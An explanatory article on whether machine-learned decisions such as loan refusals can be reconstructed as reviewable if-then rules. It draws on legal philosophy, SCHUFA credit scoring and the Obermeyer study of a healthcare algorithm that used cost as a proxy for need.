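# Reconstructing automated decisions as if-then rules: can the norms behind machine-learned decisions be made visible for review?

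## What is an if-then rule behind an automated decision?

In automated decision-making, computer programs make, or almost entirely determine, decisions about people that officials and clerks used to make, such as who gets a loan, who qualifies for a benefit, and what an insurance policy costs. Some programs apply rules that a legislature or company wrote beforehand. Others use machine learning, in which a computer works out from records of past cases how facts about people relate to an outcome.

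An if-then rule is a statement that a given outcome follows whenever stated conditions hold. "If a person is over 67 and has lived in the country for ten years, then the person receives the basic pension" would be one. The general form is

if condition₁ ∧ condition₂ ∧ condition₃, then outcome,

where ∧ stands for "and". Someone who loses under a rule of this kind knows what to attack: either a condition did not in fact hold, or the rule is a bad one. Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, proposed to describe machine-made decisions in the same form. Bayamlıoğlu, then a researcher in law and technology at Tilburg University, held that in theory one can decompose any decision that lays claim to rationality into such rules, though he added that learned systems do not readily reveal them.

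### From application to refusal

Ana, an invented applicant, asks a lender for a loan. The lender records five yes/no facts about everyone who applies:

- a permanent job
- income above €2,000 a month
- no missed payment in the last year
- three years at the same address
- debts below €5,000

Only the income fact holds for Ana, and the lender refuses her.

The five facts come from a larger set of data. Altmann's *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the German banking association, lists what a bank may want to see: salary or pension, child allowance, rental income, rent, insurance, the cost of running a car, savings, and often a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories and sells assessments of people's creditworthiness. The lender computes features from such data. A feature is one recorded or computed fact about a person that a model takes as input, and computing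 it discards information. If Ana owes €5,100, her debt feature has the same value as if she owed €50,000.

A feature can also be accurate but misleading. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, recounts a case from a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. In a field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee.

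A learned model is a program whose link between inputs and output is derived from past data rather than written by a person. To build one, the lender picks a target variable, the quantity to predict, such as default within two years. It then gathers training examples, each pairing a past borrower's features with what that borrower went on to do. A learning algorithm uses these examples to fit a function that predicts the target from the features as accurately as it can. With five yes/no features, this could mean filling in a table of 2⁵ = 32 rows, one for each combination of answers, with the share of matching past borrowers who repaid. Thirty such features would need more than a billion rows, nearly all of them empty, so in practice the algorithm fits a formula that approximates the table.

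The model outputs a score, in this case an estimate of the probability that Ana would repay. The lender turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, writes this procedure as f(x) = 1 if r(x) > t, and 0 otherwise, where x is the list of features, r(x) is the score and t is the threshold.

Where t should lie depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let D be the lender's loss on a borrower who defaults, and R the profit it forgoes when it refuses someone who would have repaid. For an applicant who will repay with probability p, approval has an expected cost of (1 − p)D and refusal an expected cost of pR. Approval is the cheaper course when

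p > D / (D + R).

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1/2, which also minimizes the number of errors. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the lender rejects people who it estimates have a 75% chance of repaying. The lender chooses whose losses to count, and a better model would not remove that choice. This calculation leaves out what Ana loses if she is refused.

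The last stage is the consequence, which here is a refusal. A lender could instead respond to a low score with a higher interest rate, a smaller loan or a referral to a caseworker.

Everyone for whom at least three of the five facts hold scores above the threshold and gets the loan, and everyone else scores below it and is refused. Of the 32 possible combinations of facts, 16 end in approval and 16 in refusal. The rule "if at least three of the five facts hold, then approve" covers them all. But nobody at the lender ever wrote that rule, no reviewer has seen it, and Ana knows only that she was refused. Here and below, a reviewer is anyone who examines a decision, whether the person affected, a caseworker, an auditor, a regulator or a court.

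### Written rules and learned rules

If a programmer had written the lender's software by hand, the rule would be in the source code, probably as a single line that counts the facts and compares the count with three. Many public agencies write software this way. They start with eligibility rules that a policy process has already produced, and automate only their application. Barocas and colleagues point out that programmers can still misread the policy, or find it vague and fill the gaps with their own judgement. Even then, the code can be checked against the policy text.

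Developers can train a model on data when no such text exists. A school, for example, may want to automate essay grading, which its teachers have always done by informal judgement. In earlier decades, engineers tried to write such judgement down as explicit rules, in programs known as expert systems, and failed in part because people cannot always explain how they reason. A model trained on graded essays does not need that explanation, but it may reach the teachers' grades in a different way. Sophisticated vocabulary tends to go with good writing, so a model that rewards long words can match the teachers' grades fairly well without checking whether the essay makes sense.

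Ana's lender predicts an outcome and acts on the prediction, rather than copying anyone's judgement. Barocas and colleagues call this practice predictive optimization. The data then determine which facts matter and how much, which leaves people to argue only about what to predict. For example, college admissions officers used to argue over how much weight to give character, need or special circumstances. With a model that predicts applicants' grades, they argue, if at all, over whether grades are the right thing to predict.

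Someone has to name the target, which makes the process more open, but the target can be badly chosen. The textbook describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that picked patients for extra care. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's healthcare as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost the system less than equally sick patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much the programme would help them. A reviewer who read every rule in that model might have found each one accurate about costs and still missed the fault, which was the choice of costs as the target. If the health system's real aim was to save money, as Barocas and colleagues note it may have been, then the objection is to that aim.

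### Bayamlıoğlu's rule-based model

To let a reviewer treat a learned system as if it were a body of rules, Bayamlıoğlu starts from an analogy with law. A court applies norms to facts to reach a result. He follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that facts by themselves give nobody a reason to act, so they never yield the result alone. If a system refuses Ana on the basis of certain facts about her, then some norm connects those facts to the refusal, even if nobody has put it into words. Bayamlıoğlu's scheme aims to reconstruct those norms, with much less attention to how the system works internally. In *Contesting Automated Decisions*, a longer article from the same year, Bayamlıoğlu (2018) concluded that contesting a decision requires far more than the disclosure of algorithms.

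The reconstruction begins with the features of the world that the system relies on to decide, which Bayamlıoğlu calls decisional cues. Ana's five are easy to list, but other systems may construct their features from other data. Bayamlıoğlu's examples include a person's level of education, whether someone speaks a dialect, and the intimacy between two people on a phone call.

Such features depend on inference rules. An inference rule leads from data about a person to a feature or a prediction. A decisional norm turns a prediction into a consequence. Bayamlıoğlu's illustration is an automated health insurer that knows what its customers search for online, and his example unfolds into a chain:

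- If a person searches for deep-fryers, then the person eats deep-fried food (inference rule).
- If a person eats deep-fried food, then the person is a high health risk (inference rule).
- If a person is a high health risk, then the premium goes up (decisional norm).

Someone can object to one link without objecting to the others. If the customer was searching for a wedding present, the search proves nothing about their diet, even if the scale of premiums is sensible. A receipt for the present could settle that dispute. Another customer may admit to eating mostly chips but still object to insurers pricing policies by diet. Evidence about what this customer eats would not settle the dispute, because the objection is about what insurers ought to be allowed to do. Bayamlıoğlu therefore asks whether an inference is informative and causally reliable enough for its purpose, but for a decisional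 norm he asks what score suffices for a loan, "and most importantly why".

In Ana's case, the inference rules are whatever links the five facts to a predicted default, and the decisional norm is the threshold. The rule "at least three of five" combines the two. Even a reviewer who somehow obtained the rule could not tell from it whether the model rates people like Ana as likely defaulters, or rates them as fairly safe while the lender has set a very strict threshold. Ana should make a different complaint in each case.

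A reviewer cannot always separate the norms behind a decision from the beliefs behind it. When a model learns to copy the decisions of past loan officers, its target variable is "refused by an officer", so each prediction already mixes the officers' norms with their beliefs about who repays.

Besides the rules, Bayamlıoğlu's scheme covers the context of the decision. He wants the person to know where the decision starts and ends, whether the system exchanges data with others, who learns of the result, what else they may use it for, and why the system did not reach a different decision. He also wants a map of the responsible actors: data brokers, service providers, operators, designers and clients, whose interests may well conflict. He regards the scheme as incomplete without this map.

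German consumer credit is a good case for including the actors. SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, publishes a score from 100 to 999 that it describes as the sum of points for twelve criteria. The previous method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. Some of the criteria resemble those of Ana's lender. For the age of a person's current address, SCHUFA's published inference rules award nothing up to the seventh month, 6 points from then on, 63 in the tenth year and 94 after twenty years, because, SCHUFA says, people who have moved recently have payment difficulties more often. The rules also award 264 points for a record without payment disruptions and 100 for a disruption that has since been resolved.

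The decisional norm is set by the company that uses the score. SCHUFA states that it cannot tell anyone which score will lead to a contract, because each company follows its own guideline and often adds its own data, such as income and occupation. A customer can therefore calculate her exact score and still not know what score she needs. In practice, the score may have more influence on the outcome than that account suggests. In a ruling on SCHUFA's earlier score, analysed by Verfassungsblog (2023), the EU's Court of Justice relied on a finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where that is so, the bureau's inference almost entirely determines the outcome before the bank applies any norm of its own.

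### Who might review Ana's refusal

Ana would want to know why she failed and what would have made a difference. A general reason may not help her much. In Latvia, refused applicants gained a right to a clear explanation on 20 November 2026. bb.lv's *Отказ в кредите теперь необходимо объяснять* (2026) describes a lender who writes that the ratio of debts to income is too high. This formally meets the lender's duty, but the applicant still does not know how high the ratio is, which debt weighs most, or whether another bank would give the same answer. Another bank might not, since, as Altmann says, every bank weights the facts differently.

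A caseworker at the lender would first check whether the five recorded facts are right, and then whether anything else matters to the case. For example, Ana's recorded debts may include one she has already paid off. But a caseworker who has never seen the rule cannot tell whether correcting that entry would change the result without running the application again.

An auditor who reads the file later, perhaps after a loan has gone bad, looks for evidence of judgement. For business loans, Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) says the file should show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, which risks mattered, and why the terms fitted those risks. Ana's file would contain only five answers and a score.

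Regulators mostly check how models perform overall. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, reviews banks' lending processes. If a bank uses an internal rating model to calculate its capital requirements, BaFin also checks that model's quality and performance, and the bank must validate it at least once a year. A model can perform well across thousands of borrowers and pass these checks but still be wrong about Ana. According to BaFin's *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019), BaFin neither oversees credit bureaus nor certifies their scoring systems, and data protection authorities monitor whether the bureaus comply with data protection law. The bureau's inference rules and the bank's decisional norm therefore fall largely under different authorities.

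A court may care most about the link between a score and any harm it caused. In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA for their scores, the names of those who had received them, and the exact method of calculation. A court in Dresden held in 2025 that SCHUFA owed them the weights of the factors. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set that judgment aside in October 2026, as Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports. The Federal Court agreed that SCHUFA had not explained its calculation transparently, but under the law then in force the plaintiffs also had to show that the score had put them at a disadvantage. A contract that fell through at about the time of a SCHUFA report would be enough. The court sent the plaintiffs back to find such evidence, which no scoring formula contains, even though they had asked for the inference rules.

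## Can every decision be broken down into conditions and outcomes?

Ana can be shown the rule behind her refusal only if there is one. Bayamlıoğlu holds that in theory there are rules behind every decision "that is claimed to be 'rational'", and that one can even infer "which rules have been followed in what order". It is easy to prove that some set of conditions and outcomes matches all of a computer's decisions. It is harder to find out which rules the decision-maker followed, and the proof does not help with that.

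### Every fixed decision is a table

Take any system that answers yes or no on the basis of n yes/no facts, and always gives the same answer to the same facts. There are 2ⁿ combinations of facts, so a table with 2ⁿ rows describes everything the system can do. For each row that ends in yes, write a rule that lists all n facts as they stand in that row. One such rule for Ana's lender, which approves anyone for whom at least three of five facts hold, is

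if permanent job ∧ income above €2,000 ∧ no missed payment ∧ ¬(three years at the same address) ∧ ¬(debts below €5,000), then approve,

where ¬ stands for "not". This rule covers its own row and no other. Write one for every row that ends in yes, refuse everyone whom no rule covers, and the rules together reproduce the table exactly. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form: a set of "and" statements with "or" between them.

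For Ana's lender, this recipe gives 16 rules, all longer than necessary. An applicant who matches the rule above but has lived at the same address for three years also gets the loan, so the address condition can be dropped. The same is true of the condition on debts. This leaves the rule "if permanent job, income above €2,000 and no missed payment, then approve". Dropping any of these three conditions would make the rule approve applicants whom the lender refuses. There are 10 minimal rules of this kind, one for each way to choose three facts out of five.

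Decisions with more than two outcomes need one set of rules for each outcome. The table can also include amounts of money, because a computer stores them to a limited number of digits, which makes the table enormous but still finite. The proof requires every input to appear in the table. If the lender replaces its model, the model's version becomes a condition, and if the software draws a random number, that number becomes one too. No such table exists for a loan officer who is stricter on some days than on others for reasons nobody records.

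The proof does not depend on the decisions being rational. If someone filled in the 32 rows by tossing a coin for each, the recipe would turn the result into rules just as reliably. Bayamlıoğlu puts "rational" in quotation marks in the phrase "claimed to be rational" and does not define it. The most useful reading is probably that the phrase concerns the decision-maker's obligations. A lender that calls its refusals rational claims to have reasons for them, and reasons apply to everyone in the same position, so the lender can hardly tell Ana that no rule was involved.

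### Rules too long to read

The proof gives no limit on the number of rules, and the number can grow very quickly.

| Approve if | Rows in the table | Rows ending in approval | Minimal approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 facts hold | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| at least 11 of 20 facts hold | 1,048,576 | 431,910 | 167,960 |
| an odd number of 20 facts hold | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 524,288 |

A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 167,960 rules would need about 58 eight-hour working days. In the odd-number case, no two rows can be merged because changing any single fact reverses the outcome, so every rule has to include all twenty facts. Each of these decisions can still be described in one short sentence if the description can refer to how many facts are true.

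The same goes for evidence that a system weighs. A weighted decision has the form

approve if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t,

where each x is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not, each w is the number of points the fact earns, and t is the pass mark. For Ana's lender, every weight is 1 and t is 3. Suppose the lender decides that a permanent job should count double. In the sum, one number changes. In the list of rules, the six that mentioned the job disappear and four shorter ones replace them, each pairing the job with one other fact. A reviewer comparing the two lists would have to work out that a single weight had moved. For SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score, the list would be hopeless. If each criterion had only five levels, there would be 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations to sort into pass and fail.

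Rules sometimes describe a decision better than a weighted sum does. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a permanent job and a good income, or a stable address and low debts. Two rules describe this policy completely, but no weighted sum can. Consider two approved applicants, one with only the job and income and the other with only the address and low debts, and two refused applicants, one with only the job and address and the other with only the income and low debts. Each pair has each of the four facts exactly once, so both pairs have the same total points. But if both approved applicants reached the pass mark and both refused applicants fell below it, the approved pair would have a higher total.

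Long lists also shrink if rules can use each other's conclusions as conditions. The odd-number decision can be made with a running tally, using rules such as "if an odd number of the first six facts hold, and the seventh does not, then an odd number of the first seven hold". About 80 such rules replace 524,288. But nobody would argue in court about whether an odd number of the first seven facts hold. A shorter list helps a reviewer only if the intermediate conclusions mean something.

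### Legal norms as conditions and consequences

Statutes are full of meaningful intermediate conclusions, such as "dependant", "resident" and "settled". Lawyers commonly describe a norm as an if-then rule, which attaches a legal consequence to certain operative facts. In *Regulation and Policy*, Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021) review at length the old dispute over how far this description applies. Some theorists want clear if-then rules so that citizens and officials know what to expect of one another. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, held that a norm provides only a frame and that whoever applies it must always decide something further. If-then rules suit tax and social security best, because the rules there often involve calculation and leave little to discretion.

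Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine philosophers of law, made the form precise in *Normative Systems* (1971). They treated a body of norms as whatever links possible cases to possible solutions. In Rodríguez's simplified definition, a case is a normative gap when the system links it to no solution. Suppose a bank's written policy has two rules: approve anyone with a permanent job and a good income, and refuse anyone who has missed a payment. These three yes/no facts make eight possible cases. The policy settles four of them, one by approval and three by refusal. It gives contradictory results for an applicant with a permanent job, a good income and a missed payment, and no result for the other three cases.

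Ana's lender has no gaps of this sort, because its model computes a score for every combination of facts, including any that no past borrower ever had. The table is therefore complete, as the proof requires. But a score for a new combination looks like any other score, so a reviewer can't tell from it that the combination is new. A judge who finds a gap in a statute can see that nobody has decided the question yet.

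*On the Concept of Legal Order*, by Alchourrón and Bulygin, discusses a further difficulty with chains of norms. Repealing a norm that merely follows from others can leave several possible systems. For example, if a bank classes self-employed people as high risks and refuses to lend to high risks, it follows that the bank refuses to lend to the self-employed. If a court forbids that result, the bank could stop classing the self-employed as high risks or start lending to some high risks, and the ruling does not determine which.

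### A statute as a computer program

In 1983 a group at Imperial College London tried the if-then form on a real and controversial statute, the British Nationality Act 1981. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they wrote it in a form of logic in which every rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Their first version of section 1(1) came to roughly this:

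- x is a British citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the act came into force, to a parent who qualifies.
- A parent qualifies if, at the time of the birth, the parent is a British citizen or is settled in the United Kingdom.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into about 500 rules over two summer months, without expert legal help. Much of what she left out concerned offences, amendments to other acts, and decisions at the discretion of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. A smaller version with 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. It prompted the user for facts about a person and, on request, printed the rule behind each conclusion. Sergot and colleagues found less imprecision and ambiguity in the text than they had expected.

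But later sections of the act kept forcing the group to change rules they had already written. One provision allows an illegitimate child to become legitimate if the parents marry, and under the act a man is the father of his legitimate children only. Whether a man is someone's parent can therefore depend on the date, so they had to revise every rule that mentioned parents. They concluded that there was no alternative to trial and error.

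They had even more trouble with "not". Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program treated any statement it could not prove as false, which works well if the records are complete. But if nobody knows who the infant's parents are, a straightforward program finds no qualifying parent, concludes that there is none, and denies the infant citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The group avoided this by putting some of the questions to the user. A lender takes a similar risk if it records "no permanent job" whenever it has no employment contract on file.

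Some clauses depended on what would have happened, such as whether a person would have become a citizen had he not died. The group replaced these with extra sets of rules, a method they called extremely tedious. For vague terms, they gave qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Where the Secretary of State could extend a time limit if he thought fit, they wrote one rule for the standard case and another that also required him to have decided to extend it.

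This last device keeps the if-then form but loses most of what a reviewer wants from it. The rule "if the loan officer thinks fit, then approve" would fit any lender's decisions. A decomposition is only as informative as its conditions, so a person who disputes the minister's decision learns nothing from a rule that refers back to that decision.

### Objections from law and moral philosophy

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that anyone could write rules whose application never calls for a fresh choice. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that law has to refer to general classes of people, acts and things, so it relies on people's ability to recognise instances of them. His best-known example, which Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* explains, is a ban on vehicles in a park. Cars are clearly vehicles, but a court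 may have to choose whether the ban covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart called this the open texture of rules. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* reports that he also thought it an advantage, because it leaves room for a reasonable reading in situations that rule-makers did not foresee.

A defender of decomposition can correctly reply that open texture affects only how facts are entered in the table. Once somebody has recorded "vehicle: yes", the outcome follows. But this means the proof covers only the step from recorded conditions to outcome. Consider a teacher applying for a loan whose contract has ended every July and begun again every September for nine years. It is unclear whether she has a permanent job, but the lender's form has a box for the answer, so someone ticks it or leaves it blank, and the rule then applies without any doubt. Whoever fills in the form, or wrote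 the software that fills it in, makes the choice that Hart would have given to a judge.

Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, credits Hart with perhaps the first clear statement of the idea that legal rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold only until something defeats them. This is a problem for if-then rules because nobody can list every possible exception beforehand. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a moral example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a reprint of an essay from 2000. Someone breaks a promise, which seems wrong. If we then learn that keeping it would have led to a death, breaking it seems right. If we also learn that breaking it led to many more deaths, it seems wrong again.

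With only these three facts, a short table can list all the verdicts, however often they reverse, but there might always be a fourth fact. The philosopher Richard Holton suggested that sound moral principles carry a hidden clause, "that's it", so that if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that the clause means no other principle overrides this one, given the facts at hand. A person can rarely be sure that the clause is satisfied. In a computer system it is satisfied automatically, because nothing outside the inputs can affect the result. This makes the decision easy to break down into conditions and outcomes, but it may also make the decision unfair. If Ana missed work because of an operation, and the lender has no field for illness, her operation cannot count as an exception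 to the rule.

Moral particularists go further and doubt that good judgement needs principles at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of this view holds that principles are "at best crutches". Jonathan Dancy, particularism's leading advocate, bases his case on what he calls holism, the idea that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but at some funerals it is a reason not to make it.

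A holistic decision can still follow a definite rule. The rule "approve if an odd number of the 20 facts hold" is extremely holistic, because each fact helps half of all applicants and harms the other half, depending on their other facts. Dancy's critics make the same point more generally. They argue that whether a reason counts for or against a decision could change in regular ways that someone could write down. Dancy replies that any principle that survived would then be a "cosmic accident".

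Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect, so there must be a table of true generalisations linking the facts to the verdicts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides deny that these generalisations are moral principles. They are enormous strings of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, and they explain nothing, and much the same is true of the 167,960 rules.

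Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the word "wrong" must stand for more than a string of alternatives. People learn the word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases with fair consistency. They argue that this would be incredible unless wrong acts had something in common, however complicated, that a learner could pick up. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) collects the replies. Jay Garfield objects that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, yet nobody has managed to state one even for the word "game". Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn typical examples instead, since they take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one. People also apply the word "jade" quite consistently, though it covers two different minerals.

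These replies are somewhat persuasive about how people use moral words, but much less so when the learner is a machine. A learned model applies one fitted formula to every new case, so a pattern certainly exists. Garfield's condition no longer applies either, because a computer can store a pattern far too long for anyone to learn. If particularists are right about human judgement, a model trained to copy it will impose a pattern where there was none, and will go wrong wherever good judges would have departed from that pattern. That would be a reason not to automate such decisions, but any that were automated could still be broken down into conditions and outcomes.

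### Fitting a rule and following one

The argument so far has shown that some set of rules agrees with everything a fixed system does, but Bayamlıoğlu wants the rules that the system followed. The American philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this distinction in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). In his example, the boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar book and the boys at another from a modern one. The two books allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, although neither guides them.

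Three clerks could take the place of the schoolboys. One counts an applicant's facts and approves if there are three, another checks the application against the ten minimal rules, and the third looks it up in the 32-row table. They always reach the same decision, so nobody can tell from the decisions which method each clerk uses.

Quine held that a rule guides someone only if that person knows it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers can also follow rules they cannot state. Quine did not reject this outright, but asked what evidence could favour one set of such rules over another that allows the same sentences. He thought the evidence would have to come from something besides the sentences people accept, such as the inferences they are willing to make. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered this criticism, but disagrees with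 it.

The nationality program explained a conclusion by printing the rules it had used to reach it. The ten approval rules for Ana's lender fit every decision its software can make, but the software doesn't use any of them to compute a score or compare it with the threshold.

That does not matter for some purposes. If Ana wants to know whether correcting her recorded debts would get her the loan, any rule that fits the whole table gives the right answer. But a rule that fits only past decisions may give the wrong one. If past applicants had only 20 of the 32 combinations of facts, then 4,096 (2¹²) different tables match the lender's records and differ only on the other 12 combinations.

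A rule that fits the whole table perfectly can still mislead once the lender changes something. Bayamlıoğlu asks for explanations that refer to the rules "operational in the system", and a rule that fits the table may not be the one the system uses. "At least three facts" and "more than half of the facts" give the same result for every applicant as long as there are five facts. If the lender then adds a sixth, savings above €1,000, an applicant for whom three of the six hold gets the loan under the first rule but not under the second. An auditor could not have worked out which result to expect from any number of earlier decisions.

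## Why does a learned model not show the rules it applies?

Even an auditor who can open the lender's software finds no rule to read, because a learned model's file contains numbers, sometimes billions, and a procedure for combining them with an applicant's features. Some of the norms behind a refusal are in those numbers. Others are in a product specification, a setting that a manager can quickly change, or the habits of the people who, years earlier, decided the cases used to train the model.

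| Where a norm can sit | What it settles | Form it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | which outcome matters | written, seldom disclosed |
| Labels in past data | which past cases count as good or bad | unwritten |
| Constructed features | which facts about a person count | written in code but undisclosed, or only in the fitted numbers |
| Weights | how much each fact counts | only in the fitted numbers |
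| Threshold | which score is enough | written, seldom disclosed |
| Action | what happens on each side of the threshold | written, partly disclosed |

A company can publish a written norm at any time, but if a norm exists only in a model's fitted numbers, someone has to reconstruct it first. If nobody wrote the norm down, there may be nobody left who can explain it.

### A target that stood for something else

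Even a simple target such as "default within two years" needs a definition. If a lender counts any payment 90 days late as a default, a borrower who fell that far behind while ill but later repaid everything is still recorded in the data as a default.

The algorithm that picked patients for extra care, mentioned earlier, had a much more serious problem of this kind. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had access to its inputs, scores and target, and to what later happened to the patients, which outsiders rarely get. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, comparing 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year.

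Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The health system asked doctors to consider enrolling their own patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted spending about equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that obstacles such as transport and childcare, along with distrust and bias in dealings with doctors, contribute to this difference.

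"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. The first was a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of risk score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%, the figure for an ideal algorithm with no racial gap in health. The second used three new models that were trained in the same way except for their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

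Even perfectly extracted rules, such as "if the patient takes insulin and spent a week in hospital, then expect high costs", would not have revealed this fault. The harm came from the norm that the most expensive patients should get the help. That norm was not among the rules, because the developers had used cost as the standard for judging them. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues from this case that an explanation must also cover the unequal access to care behind the cost figures, which nobody can find by studying the model alone.

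Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* that an audit against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. Finding the fault therefore required a second measure of the outcome. They re-examined a synthetic version of the hospital data and converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The prediction averaged 1.35 conditions, against an actual average of 1.36. But in the sickest third of cases it was too low by 0.78 conditions, and that third included 49% of the Black patients' records, compared with 33% of the White patients'. A model that they trained on cost also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which an audit confined to race would have missed.

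The doctors who reviewed patients corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Drawing patients at random from each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on its own records of 3.7 million patients. Together they changed the system's target to an index of health and cost and kept the rest of the system the same. This reduced the measured bias by 84%.

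### Labels that record other people's decisions

A label is the recorded outcome of a past case, which the developer treats as the correct answer. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives arrest data as an example of flawed labels, because police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods and the data therefore reflect where officers went as well as who broke the law.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a rule that correctly predicts arrests can be wrong about offending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record where there are more police, so if location has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes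 than the other and will probably commit fewer in future. The rule "if the person lives in a heavily policed area, then the risk is higher" would reflect patrol decisions that the model's builders did not make. It would correctly describe a model that predicts arrests but would be a wrong guide to who will offend.

Adding more features can make this worse. Using the synthetic hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features and the other on the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic facts. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

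A lender's labels are also incomplete because they cover only people who got a loan. If a branch manager refused all market traders for twenty years, the records contain no trader who repaid. The manager's norm still shapes the data by leaving traders out, but a reviewer reading the model's rules would have no reason to suspect it.

### Features that lose their meaning

Bayamlıoğlu gives two examples of odd features, spelling mistakes used in health insurance to predict whether someone is overweight and the length of a social media screen name used to score credit. Both features are easy to understand, but an applicant who learns that a screen name longer than 14 characters lowers her score can check only the count, because nobody has told her why length should matter. People who joined late may have found the short names taken and may also repay less often, or the link may be an accident.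 A developer who tests 1,000 irrelevant features against repayment, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about 50 to look useful.

Other features have no everyday meaning at all. When a lender holds hundreds of overlapping facts about each applicant, software can compress them into a few sums, such as

z = 0.41 × (rent ÷ income) − 0.37 × (years with the same phone number) + 0.22 × (share of purchases after midnight) + …

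The rule "if z is above 1.3, then refuse" has the right form, but Ana could check each input to z, confirm that the lender had added them up correctly, and still not know what z measures. She could therefore hardly offer evidence that her z should be lower. Bayamlıoğlu warns that after such processing it may be impossible to clarify how the output relates to any specific feature. With a hand-made feature, somebody could at least disclose the line of code that defines it. In a neural network, a model built from layers of such sums, training also sets the multipliers, and each layer takes the previous layer's results as its inputs.

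### Facts that stand in for one another

Different weights can also fit the same data equally well. Suppose Ana's lender starts recording whether an applicant's employer pays into a pension, and the past borrowers with such a pension were exactly those with permanent jobs. The lender can then give one point for the job and none for the pension, or the reverse, or half a point for each. Each past borrower gets the same score from all three models. Which model the lender gets may depend on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet, yet someone with neither a permanent job nor a pension would get a different reason for refusal from each. The models may even reach different decisions about a new applicant who has only one of the two, an example of predictive multiplicity.

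Real features seldom match so exactly, but strong correlation is enough to cause trouble. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can have all of these properties:

- faithful: it agrees with the model it describes
- stable: it stays the same when the developer retrains the model
- complete: it puts every feature above or below every other

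When features are correlated, two good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same when one model replaces the other is therefore wrong about one of them. Ranking the features as tied avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete.

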